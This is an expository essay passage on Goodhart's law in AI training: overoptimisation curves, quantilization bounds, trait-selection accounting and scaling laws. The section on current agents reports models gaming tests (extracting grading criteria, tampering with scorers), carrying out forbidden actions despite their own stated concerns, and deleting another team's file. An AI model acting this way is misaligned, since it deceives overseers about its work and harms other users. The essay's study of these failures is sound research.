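Adversarial failure requires a second agent with its own aims. In a well-known story, possibly untrue, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. Manheim and Garrabrant also model a subtler case. The regulator selects on M = G + X, and another agent, who wants some quantity H, acts beforehand to favour states in which the product H × X is high. When the regulator picks the state with the highest M, that state tends to have a large X and, because of what the agent did, a large H as well. There are few good remedies. Keeping the metric secret works only until the agent guesses it, and aligning the agent's aims with the regulator's is the alignment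 problem itself.

### When a classification becomes a tool

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful, and that Goodhart's original law doesn't seem to be about ordinary regression. It also notes that some categories have statistical definitions while the adversarial one is about agents, though this came to bother its author less.

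In practice, one symptom can fit several categories. Suppose a language model is rewarded for answers that people like and begins to write very long ones. The failure is extremal if length improved the answers up to a point that the model has now passed, and causal if length and quality only went together because informative answers tend to be long. Capping the length would fix an extremal failure, but if the failure is causal, the designer should stop rewarding length altogether. The taxonomy usefully suggests checking for both, but it doesn't specify what the cap should be.

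Vincenti's group similarly knew the kinds of airflow over its triangular wings but still had to measure the wings' drag. A list of failure modes becomes a design tool only when it includes a number, such as how much optimisation is safe or the most harm that can result. Researchers have since produced both kinds of number.

### Overoptimisation curves

Developers often train a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then optimise a language model against its scores. Measuring how this affects the true quality of the answers would require asking people for their opinions repeatedly during optimisation, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which defined which answers were truly better. They used it to label 100,000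 pairs of answers, trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and optimised language models of the GPT-3 series against the proxies. This let them measure the gold score at every stage. The models are several generations old, but the experimental design is still instructive.

They optimised the proxy by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n selection, in which the language model generates n answers to each prompt and the one with the highest proxy score is kept.

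To say how far either method had moved from the original policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the new policy gives, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. It is zero if nothing has changed. If the old policy gave one of two answers at random and the new one always gives the same answer, the ratio is 2 and the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. For best-of-n selection there is a formula:

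KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Picking the best of 10 answers therefore moves the policy by 1.4, the best of 1,000 by 5.9 and the best of 60,000 by 10. Close to the starting point, KL grows with the square of the change in the policy, so Gao and colleagues took its square root, d, as their measure of distance. The gold score, R, then followed these curves, measured from its starting value:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

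Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α describes how fast the true score improves at first, and β describes how strongly that improvement diminishes. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance.

With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n selection does best at d = 2, which takes about 150 answers per prompt and improves the gold score by one standard deviation. The improvement shrinks to 0.66 standard deviations at 60,000 answers and would disappear only at about 24 million. It is therefore difficult to overdo best-of-n selection by accident. Reinforcement learning moves a policy much farther, because each step starts from where the last one ended.

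Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to 60,000, where the curve correctly predicted the results. They also found that the coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and that larger proxies lost less of their early gains. A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but didn't overoptimise more. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from the original. In these experiments the penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the original policy, though Gao and colleagues suspected that this result depended on their settings.

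"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also relates its curves to the four mechanisms. If the proxy's errors were normal and independent of true value, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. The gold score fell, so regressional failure could not fully explain the results. The paper attributes the fall, and most of β, to extremal failure, in which the optimised answers became less and less like those the proxy had learned from. It attributes the gap between the initial slopes of the proxy and gold scores to regressional failure. It expects causal failure to look much like regressional failure, and considers its models too weak for adversarial failure.

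This mapping interprets the curves but does not test the taxonomy, because the experiment never varied one mechanism while holding the others fixed. It is still useful for judging which losses retraining the proxy can reduce. Developers can collect fresh labels and retrain the proxy several times during optimisation. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance into k rounds raises the final score by βd ln k. Retraining therefore recovers some of the score lost through the β term but does not reduce the regressional loss.

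The curves are an empirical regularity, like the 62 per cent contraction of a jet from a sharp-edged hole, and designers should trust them for similar reasons and within similar limits. They were measured using a model in place of human judgement, so they leave out the cases in which people themselves prefer the worse answer. Distances also cannot be compared between methods. Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could manipulate the proxy, which many models could do by 2026.

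### Why rare, large errors decide the outcome

Under the regressional formula, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected value, yet the gold scores fell. How often the proxy makes very large errors may explain this discrepancy.

Suppose a grader scores programs whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It measures quality perfectly, except that one program in a thousand, good or bad, triggers a bug that adds a random bonus between 100 and 1,000. A developer generates some programs and keeps the one with the highest score.

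| Programs compared | Chance that the winner triggers the bug | Expected quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.91 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.50 |

Selection helps until the developer compares enough programs to include one that benefits from the bug. After that, the winner is the program with the largest bonus, which is unrelated to its quality. With ten thousand programs, the winner is on average no better than a program picked at random.

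*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves general results of this sort for errors that are independent of the goal. The results depend on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly the probability of an error declines as its size grows. The decline is extremely fast in a normal distribution, but in a power law it follows only a fixed power of the size, so an error ten times as large might be a thousand times rarer, and enormous errors do occur. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and defines four outcomes by what happens to the true value as selection becomes ever stricter.

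| Goal | Error | True value under ever stricter selection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | Independent, with a thinner tail than the goal's | Keeps rising, and the metric stays informative | None |
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising, though the metric tells top candidates apart less and less well | Benign |
| Between 0 and 1 | Independent, exponential | Rises, then levels off below its maximum | Weak |
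| Between 0 and 1 | Independent, power law | Rises, then falls back to the average of unselected candidates | Weak |
| Exponential | Power law, largest where the goal is low | Falls to its minimum | Strong |

The last column uses the 2025 names. In 2024, El-Mhamdi and Hoang used "strong" whenever metric and goal became negatively correlated among the top candidates, which included the independent power law. That case is called weak under the 2025 names.

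A high correlation between metric and goal is little help in determining which row applies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that if the errors are normal, a metric with a correlation of 0.99 remains useful for choosing among the top candidates until one keeps only about the best one in 50 billion. If the goal has a maximum and the errors follow a power law, keeping fewer than the best 14 per cent can become counterproductive with the same correlation. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would then require a correlation of 0.99995. The figures for power-law errors are worst-case in one respect, because they assume that the goal has a maximum. If the goal follows a power law instead, selection can become counterproductive much later, in one of their examples only at about the best one in four million.

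Errors that depend on the goal can do more damage, because selection finds the states with the largest errors, and these may be the worst states. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the true value falls without limit even though the error has mean zero and the same small variance at every level of the goal. Nor does the tail alone determine the outcome when the error depends on the goal. In the strong case that Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse, a thinner tail makes the true value fall faster, the reverse of the usual pattern.

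El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender, where the link came from feedback. The user has a fixed underlying taste but comes to prefer whatever the system has already shown. The metric understated this effect, and its correlation with the goal across 100,000 versions of the algorithm was 0.8. The version that scored best on the metric had a true score of 986, while the highest available true score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider so simple a model strong evidence about real recommenders, but it shows that picking the version with the best metric can give a very poor result even when the metric correlates fairly well with the goal.

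Heavy tails also undermine the KL divergence as a safeguard. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a 2024 proof that, if the proxy's scores have a heavy tail, some policy always combines an arbitrarily high proxy score with a small divergence and a low true reward. Suppose that the original policy's answers score above one million with probability 10⁻¹⁸, as a power law with an exponent of 3 implies. A new policy gives such an answer once in a thousand times and otherwise behaves as before. Its average proxy score is at least 1,000, although 999 answers in a thousand are exactly as good as they were. Its divergence is about 0.001 × ln(10¹⁵), or 0.03, far less than that of picking the best of ten answers. This could not happen with normal errors, because a score of one million would be so improbable under the original policy that the divergence would be enormous.

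Using these results for design requires knowing how the error behaves in its far tail, which is hard to find out. A team that inspected 100 randomly chosen programs from the example with the faulty grader would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing no trace of the bug. An engineer who doubts the assumed pressure on the step of a widening pipe can drill a hole and attach a gauge. There is no comparable measurement for the tail of a proxy's error, because the cases that matter hardly ever occur until something optimises for them.

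### A bound that holds for any proxy

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method whose guarantee doesn't depend on the proxy's errors. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the method as quantilization. The designer starts with a reasonably safe distribution of actions, such as the plans a competent person might propose, each with its probability. The system ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q (the top tenth if q is 0.1), and picks at random from those in proportion to their original probabilities.

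Write D(a) for the probability of an action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The bound takes three steps:

1. The actions that survive the ranking have a total probability of q under D. To make their probabilities add up to 1 again, the system divides each by q. All other actions get a probability of zero.
2. So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before: Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.
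3. Let h(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never less than zero. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a)

The expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if the system imitated the trusted distribution. The proxy determines which actions are kept, but this bound does not depend on the proxy, so it holds even if the proxy is badly wrong, has heavy tails or comes from an adversary.

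In the example with the faulty grader, one program in a thousand triggers the bug, and all of these programs are in the top tenth. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore picks one of them 1 per cent of the time, ten times the original rate. The expected quality is about 0.95, slightly better than the best of 100 programs achieved. With q = 0.001, every program in the top fraction triggers the bug, and the upper bound on the probability of picking one is 1, which provides no guarantee.

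Like the rotor limit of 16/27, this bound covers a whole class of devices without describing their interiors. But the rotor limit holds for any open rotor that meets its assumptions, whereas the factor of 1/q applies only to a system built as a quantilizer. The bound is also relative, so turning it into an amount of harm requires a closure assumption about the rate of harm under the trusted distribution. That rate is much easier to check than the tail of the proxy's error, because it concerns ordinary behaviour.

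Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee requires an upper limit on the part of the value that the proxy leaves out. Otherwise large hidden benefits can mask large hidden harms. Suppose that half of the trusted actions carry a hidden benefit of 1,000 and half a hidden harm of 1,000. The hidden effects average zero, but if the proxy ranks the harmful half on top, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 loses 1,000 every time. Carey proves that with no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has any guarantee. Where the limit does exist, Taylor shows that quantilizers are the best strategy with this kind of bounded cost.

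MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers also do poorly in repeated games. If a system with q = 0.1 makes three choices in a row, a particular sequence of three actions can become 1,000 times as likely as under the trusted distribution, and so can a harm that needs all three. Ranking whole plans instead of single steps keeps the factor at ten, if the designer has a trusted distribution over whole plans.

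Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a car in a valley earned reward for being far to the right, although the true aim was to finish quickly. In another, a one-legged hopper earned reward for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers learned from human play and beat ordinary optimisers on all three tasks by the true measure. Compared with plain imitation, they were clearly better only in the hopper task and somewhat worse in the other two. The guarantee applied only to pinball, so a bound on harm is evidently a poor guide to how much good the method will do. A trained network also only approximates the quantilizer defined in the theorem.

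Best-of-n selection has a similar bound. An action can win only if it appears among the n candidates, and the chance of that is at most n times its original probability. So picking the best of ten answers multiplies the expected harm by at most ten, whatever the proxy. A limit on the KL divergence does not guarantee this. In the example with scores above one million, the divergence was only 0.03, but those answers had become 10¹⁵ times as likely. The bound depends on the largest ratio of new to original probability, whereas the divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, so a designer who fears rare disasters should limit the largest ratio.

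### How often current agents cheat

An agent that earns a good score without doing its task is "reward hacking", or cheating. In 2026, several groups measured how often this happens. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, keeps a public record called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent of runs.

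Even the lowest of these rates matters for an agent that works all day. If each run independently has a 0.8 per cent chance of cheating, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 runs is 55 per cent.

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the tasks and on what the agents are told about them. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at an early set of programming tasks, for instance by trying to extract the grading criteria from the test software. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. A third of them cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work, and cheating then spread between agents.

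Counts of cheating also depend on detection. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, counted an action as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope of a test or broke an explicit rule. It used a language model to search the records of each run and treats its counts as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases. NIST, the American standards agency, had people confirm each successful cheat that its search tool found, but it also presents its totals as detections, not absolute rates.

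One way round the problem is to plant exploits whose use can be detected. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds them to an established set of programming tasks, so that a program can reliably record whether an agent used one. The same set-up can test whether a prompt that warns against some exploits also prevents others that it doesn't mention. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) is more naturalistic. It gives 13 models multi-step tasks in which they can skip a verification or infer an answer from stray data.

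The taxonomy predicted the kinds of cheating well. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's causal diagrams from 2018 shows a regulator setting the metric directly and leaving the goal untouched, as agents do when they tamper with their scorer. Faisal describes another case from Gray Swan's tests, in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. This is a clear case of extremal failure, because free space was a fair metric as long as people deleted only what nobody needed.

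It did not predict how often any of this would happen, or which models would do it. In Gray Swan's results, one of the strongest models has the lowest rate of cheating. This doesn't fit a simple reading of Manheim and Garrabrant, who reason that Goodhart effects matter more the more power goes into optimising the proxy. On that reading, the most capable models should cheat most. How developers trained each model evidently matters at least as much as how capable it is.

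The adversarial category is also hard to apply because it presupposes an agent with a different goal, and the records do not show what an agent's goal is. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions in AISI's cybersecurity tests but carried them out anyway. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. This behaviour could come from a hidden aim, or from training that made the habit of finishing tasks stronger than the habit of obeying rules.

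Measured rates are more useful when combined with the bound on selection. If an agent cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs, and a developer runs it ten times on each task and keeps the result with the best test score, at most 8 per cent of the kept results can involve cheating, however easily the tests are fooled. In the worst case, where cheats always get the top score, the figure is 7.7 per cent, which is close to the bound. For an agent that cheats in 62.8 per cent of runs, the bound is useless even for a choice between two results, because it exceeds 100 per cent. The calculation assumes that the developer's tasks resemble the scenarios in which the rate was measured and that the agent stays the same. If the developer uses the test scores to train the agent further, the bound no longer applies, because training can make a cheat more likely by any factor.

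## Accounting for what training selects

Training can make a cheat more common by any factor, so a designer needs to add up the changes from each update to forecast how common a habit will be when training ends. An engineer analysing a pump would first look for a conserved quantity. The quantities that training conserves, at least approximately, are properties of the weights rather than of behaviour.

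### What training conserves

Gradient flow is the mathematicians' name for training in infinitely small steps. Take a model with only two weights, u and v, which multiplies its input by uv, and suppose that it should learn to multiply by 6. With an error of ½(uv − 6)², the weights change at the rates

du/dt = (6 − uv)v and dv/dt = (6 − uv)u

The rate of change of u² is 2u × du/dt, and that of v² is 2v × dv/dt. Both equal 2uv(6 − uv), so u² − v² never changes. If training starts from u = 2 and v = 1, this difference is always 3. Training stops when uv = 6, and the only positive numbers that meet both conditions are about u = 2.77 and v = 2.16. We can therefore find the final values without following the path of training, just as the momentum balance gives the pressure beyond a widening pipe without describing the eddies.

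Larger networks obey similar laws. If a hidden unit replaces negative sums with zero, the sum of its squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights stays constant. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2023) showed how to count the independent laws for a given network. In the architectures it examined, the known laws were the only ones. Their 2025 paper *Transformative or Conservative?* extended the work to transformers, the kind of network behind language models. It also showed that studying a single block of a network alone is enough to find that block's laws.

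Real training takes steps of finite size, so the conservation laws hold only approximately. In the two-weight example, a step size of 0.1 cuts u² − v² from 3 to 2.52 in the first step, and training ends near u = 2.71 and v = 2.21. Developers also commonly use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights. u² − v² then shrinks at a known rate, so it obeys a balance equation with a decay term instead of a conservation law.

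These laws reveal little about how a model behaves, partly because there are few of them. A layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 1,000 outputs has two million weights but only 1,000 conserved numbers. More importantly, the laws concern differences that don't affect the output. A model with u = 6 and v = 1 gives the same answers as one with u = 2.77 and v = 2.16. The law exists because doubling u and halving v doesn't change their product, and it fixes the relative sizes of the two weights for a given product. This can affect how fast a model learns, and in a large network it can influence which of several well-fitting functions training finds. But u² − v² would stay at 3 whatever the target was, so it can't show whether the training data taught honesty or deception.

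### A balance for traits

Designers care about traits, which are properties of a model's answers such as flattery or cheating. Training can create and destroy traits, so a balance for them needs a term for creation. Teun van der Weij and colleagues proposed such an account, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026). The other contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework quantifies which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common, so that developers can address the cause of a bad trait. They tested it on several training pipelines and models.

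The work follows Apollo Research's decision to move evaluations of existing models to second priority because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do" (*Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026).

Any correct decomposition of a change in traits has to agree with an equation that George Price published in 1970 for evolutionary biology. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived it for language models. Give each answer a trait score s, such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level T is the average score over the model's answers. Let ω be an answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then

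ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

E is an average over the old policy's answers, and the covariance Cov(ω, s) is the average of ω × s minus the product of their separate averages. This first term measures selection, and it is positive if the update favours answers that have the trait. The second term, transmission, measures changes in the scores of the answers themselves. It is zero for any trait readable from the text, because a flattering answer is flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It matters for traits that researchers measure inside the network, because an update can change how the model represents a concept.

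Suppose the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, and one update raises the probability of every correct answer by a fifth and lowers that of every wrong answer by a fifth.

| Answer | Before | ω | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and flattering | 30% | 1.2 | 36% |
| Correct and plain | 20% | 1.2 | 24% |
| Wrong and flattering | 10% | 0.8 | 8% |
| Wrong and plain | 40% | 0.8 | 32% |

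Flattery rises from 40 to 44 per cent of answers. The average of ω × s is 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.44. Since ω averages 1 and s averages 0.4, the covariance is 0.44 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.04, which matches the rise. Flattery spread without being rewarded, because it was more common among the correct answers. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking.

The selection term can also be split into a contribution from each training pressure, because the covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances. If a penalty on length subtracts 0.06 from ω for flattering answers, which tend to be long, and adds 0.04 for plain ones, it contributes 0.4 × (−0.06) = −0.024 to the change in the trait. The reward for correctness still contributes 0.04, so flattery rises by 1.6 percentage points instead of 4. A developer can compare the two contributions to see which pressure to change.

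### What the tests of the equation show

Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation on a policy small enough for exact calculation, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended on a hidden quality, and the researchers set the correlation between the trait and that quality. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative, and the equation reproduced every curve.

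They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with about half a billion weights, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Except in a control group, each training prompt included a suggested answer, which was right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on correctness. To measure sycophancy, they gave the model 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints, and compared how often it chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested that answer and when it suggested another. Summed over 100 updates, the estimated covariances closely matched the changes measured from separate samples.

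That match is useful, but it is not evidence for a theory of training, because the Price equation is an accounting identity in the sense used for the tank with a hole in it. The equation follows from the definitions of T, s and ω, so it would hold even if training rewarded answers at random. The experiment tested whether a few samples per question are enough to estimate ω and s accurately.

Biologists have the same difficulty with a related result, Ronald Fisher's theorem that the natural selection of genes raises average fitness at a rate that depends on the genetic variation in fitness. Stillwell (2026), in *A finite-population bound on the selection limit*, points out that this theorem is an identity too. It takes the population's current gene frequencies as given and doesn't determine how far short of the maximum the population will be when selection has finished. Stillwell derives a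 bound on that gap under further assumptions, including that selection greatly outweighs chance at every gene involved.

### What has to be measured before it predicts

To calculate ω, the missing quantity in the Price equation, Soubki and colleagues took answers from one version of the model and measured how probable they were under the next. The next version exists only after the update, so the equation explains a change that has already happened. The equation also holds on prompts not used in training, but only because ω already includes every effect that training on some prompts has on the others.

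A forecast needs a closure assumption that links ω to quantities the designer knows before training. The simplest is that an update changes an answer's probability by a fraction proportional to the difference between its reward and the average reward. In the flattery example, ω is then 1 + 0.4 × (reward − 0.5), and the trait changes by 0.4 times the covariance between reward and flattery. That covariance is 0.10, and a designer can estimate it by sampling answers before training. Under this assumption, the probabilities of all correct answers grow in the same proportion, so flattery can never exceed its share of the correct answers, which is 60 per cent.

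For a neural network the link is more complicated, because reinforcing one answer can also change the probabilities of others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation like the ones biologists use for competing types in a population, in which an answer's probability grows in proportion to its current probability and its fitness. The fitness is the sum of the effects of all the answers that training reinforced, including answers to other questions, each weighted by how strongly reinforcing that answer changes the probability of this one. These weights depend on the network and can change at every training step, so a designer can't determine them from the reward.

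Even in a model with no such links between answers, equal rewards do not lead to equal growth. The alignment research group Geodesic studied a policy that gives each option i its own adjustable number θᵢ, with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^θᵢ. Following the gradient raises θᵢ at the rate

pᵢ × (reward of i − average reward)

When two options have the same high reward, training reinforces the more common one more strongly, so its lead keeps growing. Geodesic proves that the ratio of the more common option to the less common one always increases and calls this a rich-get-richer effect.

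This policy obeys a conservation law of its own, so the outcome can be calculated exactly. If two options have the same reward, their values of e^(−θ) change at the same rate, and the difference between those values stays constant. For the four kinds of answer in the flattery example, this means that flattering answers make up about 73 per cent of the correct ones by the time the model is right 90 per cent of the time. Their share is 91 per cent at 99 per cent accuracy and approaches 100 per cent with further training. Under the other closure assumption, it stayed at 60 per cent. Both forecasts satisfy the Price equation throughout training, much as two guesses about the pressure on the step of a widening pipe both satisfy the momentum balance.

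Here a conservation law does determine behavior. This requires every option to have its own number, but a neural network's answers share weights. It also requires training to use the exact gradient. When Geodesic simulated training from small samples of attempts, the option that ended up most likely could differ between runs with the same starting point and rewards, depending on what the policy happened to try first. In that case, a designer can predict only the probability of each outcome.

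Rare traits are the hardest to forecast, and they may also matter most. Suppose one answer in a million contains a cheat, and each update multiplies the odds of cheating by 1.2. After 76 updates, about half of the answers contain one. But for the first 37 updates, fewer than one answer in a thousand does, so a sample of a few hundred would usually contain no cheats, and the covariance estimated from it would be zero.

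### Which policy comes first

Geodesic also gave two strategies different rewards. Honest work earned 0.8 on average, because the model could solve only 80 per cent of the tasks, while a hack that always worked earned 1. If the hack was rare enough at the start, the policy learned to work honestly first. With enough further training it switched to the hack, because the gradient in this setup always leads to the highest reward eventually. Starting with a policy that rarely hacks can therefore delay the hack for a long time, but doesn't prevent it.

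When two motives produce the same behaviour in training, the reward can't favour either. Geodesic modelled an aligned and a misaligned motive that differ only in situations outside training. Whichever was more common at the start took over, and the training records of the different runs looked identical. The group stresses that its toy models don't prove that language models behave this way.

A different theory explains the order in which policies appear by how complex they are. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, study an idealised learner that weighs all possible settings of the weights against its experience. Leaving out smaller terms, this learner favours the kind of policy with the lowest value of

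nG + λ ln n

where n is the number of episodes it has seen, G is the policy's regret, or shortfall from the best possible reward, and λ measures its complexity. Suppose a simple policy has a regret of 0.10 and a complexity of 5, and a better one has a regret of 0.02 and a complexity of 20. The learner prefers the simple policy until about 1,350 episodes and then switches.

Elliott and colleagues looked for such switches in a grid world where an agent must reach a piece of cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the rest. The agent first learned to wander up and left, then to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and only later to go straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply and complexity rose. If training had stopped halfway, the designer would have had an agent that heads for a corner. The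 theory predicts such stages but not how the agent will behave in each one. Measuring λ also requires access to the weights, and the exact relation between the idealised learner and ordinary training is an open question.

### Whether varied training favours reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay that came before Trait Selection Decomposition, applies the idea of selection to reward-seeking, a trait that worries alignment researchers. The essay uses "reward-seeker" to mean a model that habitually reasons about how to get a high reward and then acts on that reasoning. A model that has learned good habits for each task can get just as high a reward without reasoning about it. The essay examines when training will favour reward-seekers over models that rely on such habits.

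Its toy model divides every attempt at a task into those that use reward-seeking reasoning and those that rely on a local skill. Three kinds of quantity decide which one wins:

- **Skill gap:** how much more reward the reward-seeking attempts earn at the start.
- **Learnability:** how quickly each approach improves with use. Both can eventually reach a perfect score.
- **Transfer:** how much training on one task, or environment, strengthens the same reasoning or skill in others.

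With a single environment, reward-seeking can win out over the local skill because it starts ahead and the local skill doesn't catch up soon enough. It can also win when the two start out equal, if it improves much faster.

Transfer becomes more important as the number of environments grows. Suppose a developer divides 100 units of training equally among environments. A local skill benefits only from training in its own environment, while reward-seeking also gets a tenth of the benefit of training in each of the others. With one environment, each receives 100 units. With ten, a local skill receives 10 units and reward-seeking receives 10 + 9 = 19. With a hundred, they receive 1 and 10.9. Going from ten environments to a hundred therefore reduces the support for a local skill by 90%, but reduces the support for reward-seeking by less than half.

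The essay hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In its simulations, adding environments could offset a lower initial probability of reward-seeking. Each tenfold drop in that probability required multiplying the number of environments by about the same factor. The pattern also appeared when environments differed in difficulty and similarity, as long as reward-seeking had an advantage on average and transferred no worse than local skills.

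*Physics of RL* warns against taking the details of its model too seriously. The model assumes that every attempt is wholly one kind or the other, that effects from different environments simply add up, and that improving a local skill doesn't help a reward-seeker do the task. The last assumption is clearly unrealistic, since an agent that wants a reward for working code still has to write code. The essay describes testing the model on existing training runs as hopeless, because nobody can isolate each assumption in them. It proposes building small language models with known skill gaps and measuring how they develop. The evidence from real models is mixed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tested the open model Olmo 3 and could not reproduce an effect that Apollo Research and OpenAI had reported in a test for reward-seeking.

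One reader of the essay pointed out that arithmetic also generalises across tasks but is not reward-seeking. This limits the conclusion considerably, because the argument about transfer favours every broadly useful skill, including careful reading and checking one's work. Varied training should favour reward-seeking over these skills only if it gets reward that they don't. The same reader wanted the model to include how hard a skill is to learn. If reward-seeking replaces many separate skills, there is less to learn, and training should select it from almost any starting point. If it depends on those skills, it is one more thing to learn, and training should select against it.

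Another reader objected that the essay merges the question of whether an agent plans ahead with the question of whether it treats the grading process as something it can influence. An agent could plan carefully to maximise the number of steps a user walks without caring about the program that counts them. The essay's author had already said that the model isn't meant to separate good behaviour from bad, since a reward-seeker might behave very badly or perfectly well in new situations.

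Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that do as well as possible under training, and isn't specially favoured among them. It adds that developers may be able to make aligned motives do almost as well. If so, a forecast that training selects for "whatever earns reward everywhere" would still leave open which of these motives a model ends up with, and they may lead to different conduct after training. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) uses the framework more modestly, to ask whether a change to training alters a model's actions or its motives, and urges humility about predicting the effects on motives.

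### Scaling laws

The hope behind *Physics of RL* is that most details of training wash out and a handful of large-scale quantities govern the result. This has already happened for one measure, the loss, which is the average error a language model makes in predicting text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to more than 400 training runs:

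loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of text in the training data. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion pieces, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Such formulas are called scaling laws. Their only inputs are quantities that go into training, so developers can choose a model's size before building it, without having to explain what its weights will do. Like the overoptimisation curves, scaling laws are patterns found by experiment, and the constants describe one type of network and one mixture of text.

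The loss is an average over all text, so most of the traits a designer worries about barely affect it. If a model's loss rose by 1 on one passage in 100,000, its average loss would rise by 0.00001, far less than the error of the formula. Two models with the same loss can therefore respond completely differently to a rare request. Reinforcement learning also changes a model's traits after the stage this formula covers.

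A designer could instead measure a trait at several sizes or stages of training and fit a curve to it directly, as Gao and colleagues did for the true quality of answers. The danger is that the trend may change beyond the measured range. In Geodesic's example with the hack, a policy can look increasingly honest for a long stretch of training and then shift sharply towards hacking, with no change in the reward or the tasks, so a curve fitted to the first stretch would forecast honest work indefinitely.

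## Behavioural invariants: relations that should hold whatever is inside

A behavioural invariant is a relation between a system's outputs on related inputs that the designer requires to hold whatever happens inside the system. For example, rewording a legal case should not change who wins it. Designers can specify and check such relations even when they can't predict which traits training will produce.

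An invariant can be tested without knowing the right answers, whereas a benchmark score requires an answer key. If a model decides for the tenant under one wording of a dispute and for the landlord under another, at least one verdict is wrong, even if nobody can tell which. A model can break an invariant, so the designer has to check whether it holds. Conservation of mass, by contrast, holds for every pump, so an engineer whose figures don't balance looks for a leak or a faulty gauge.

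### Testing software without the right answers

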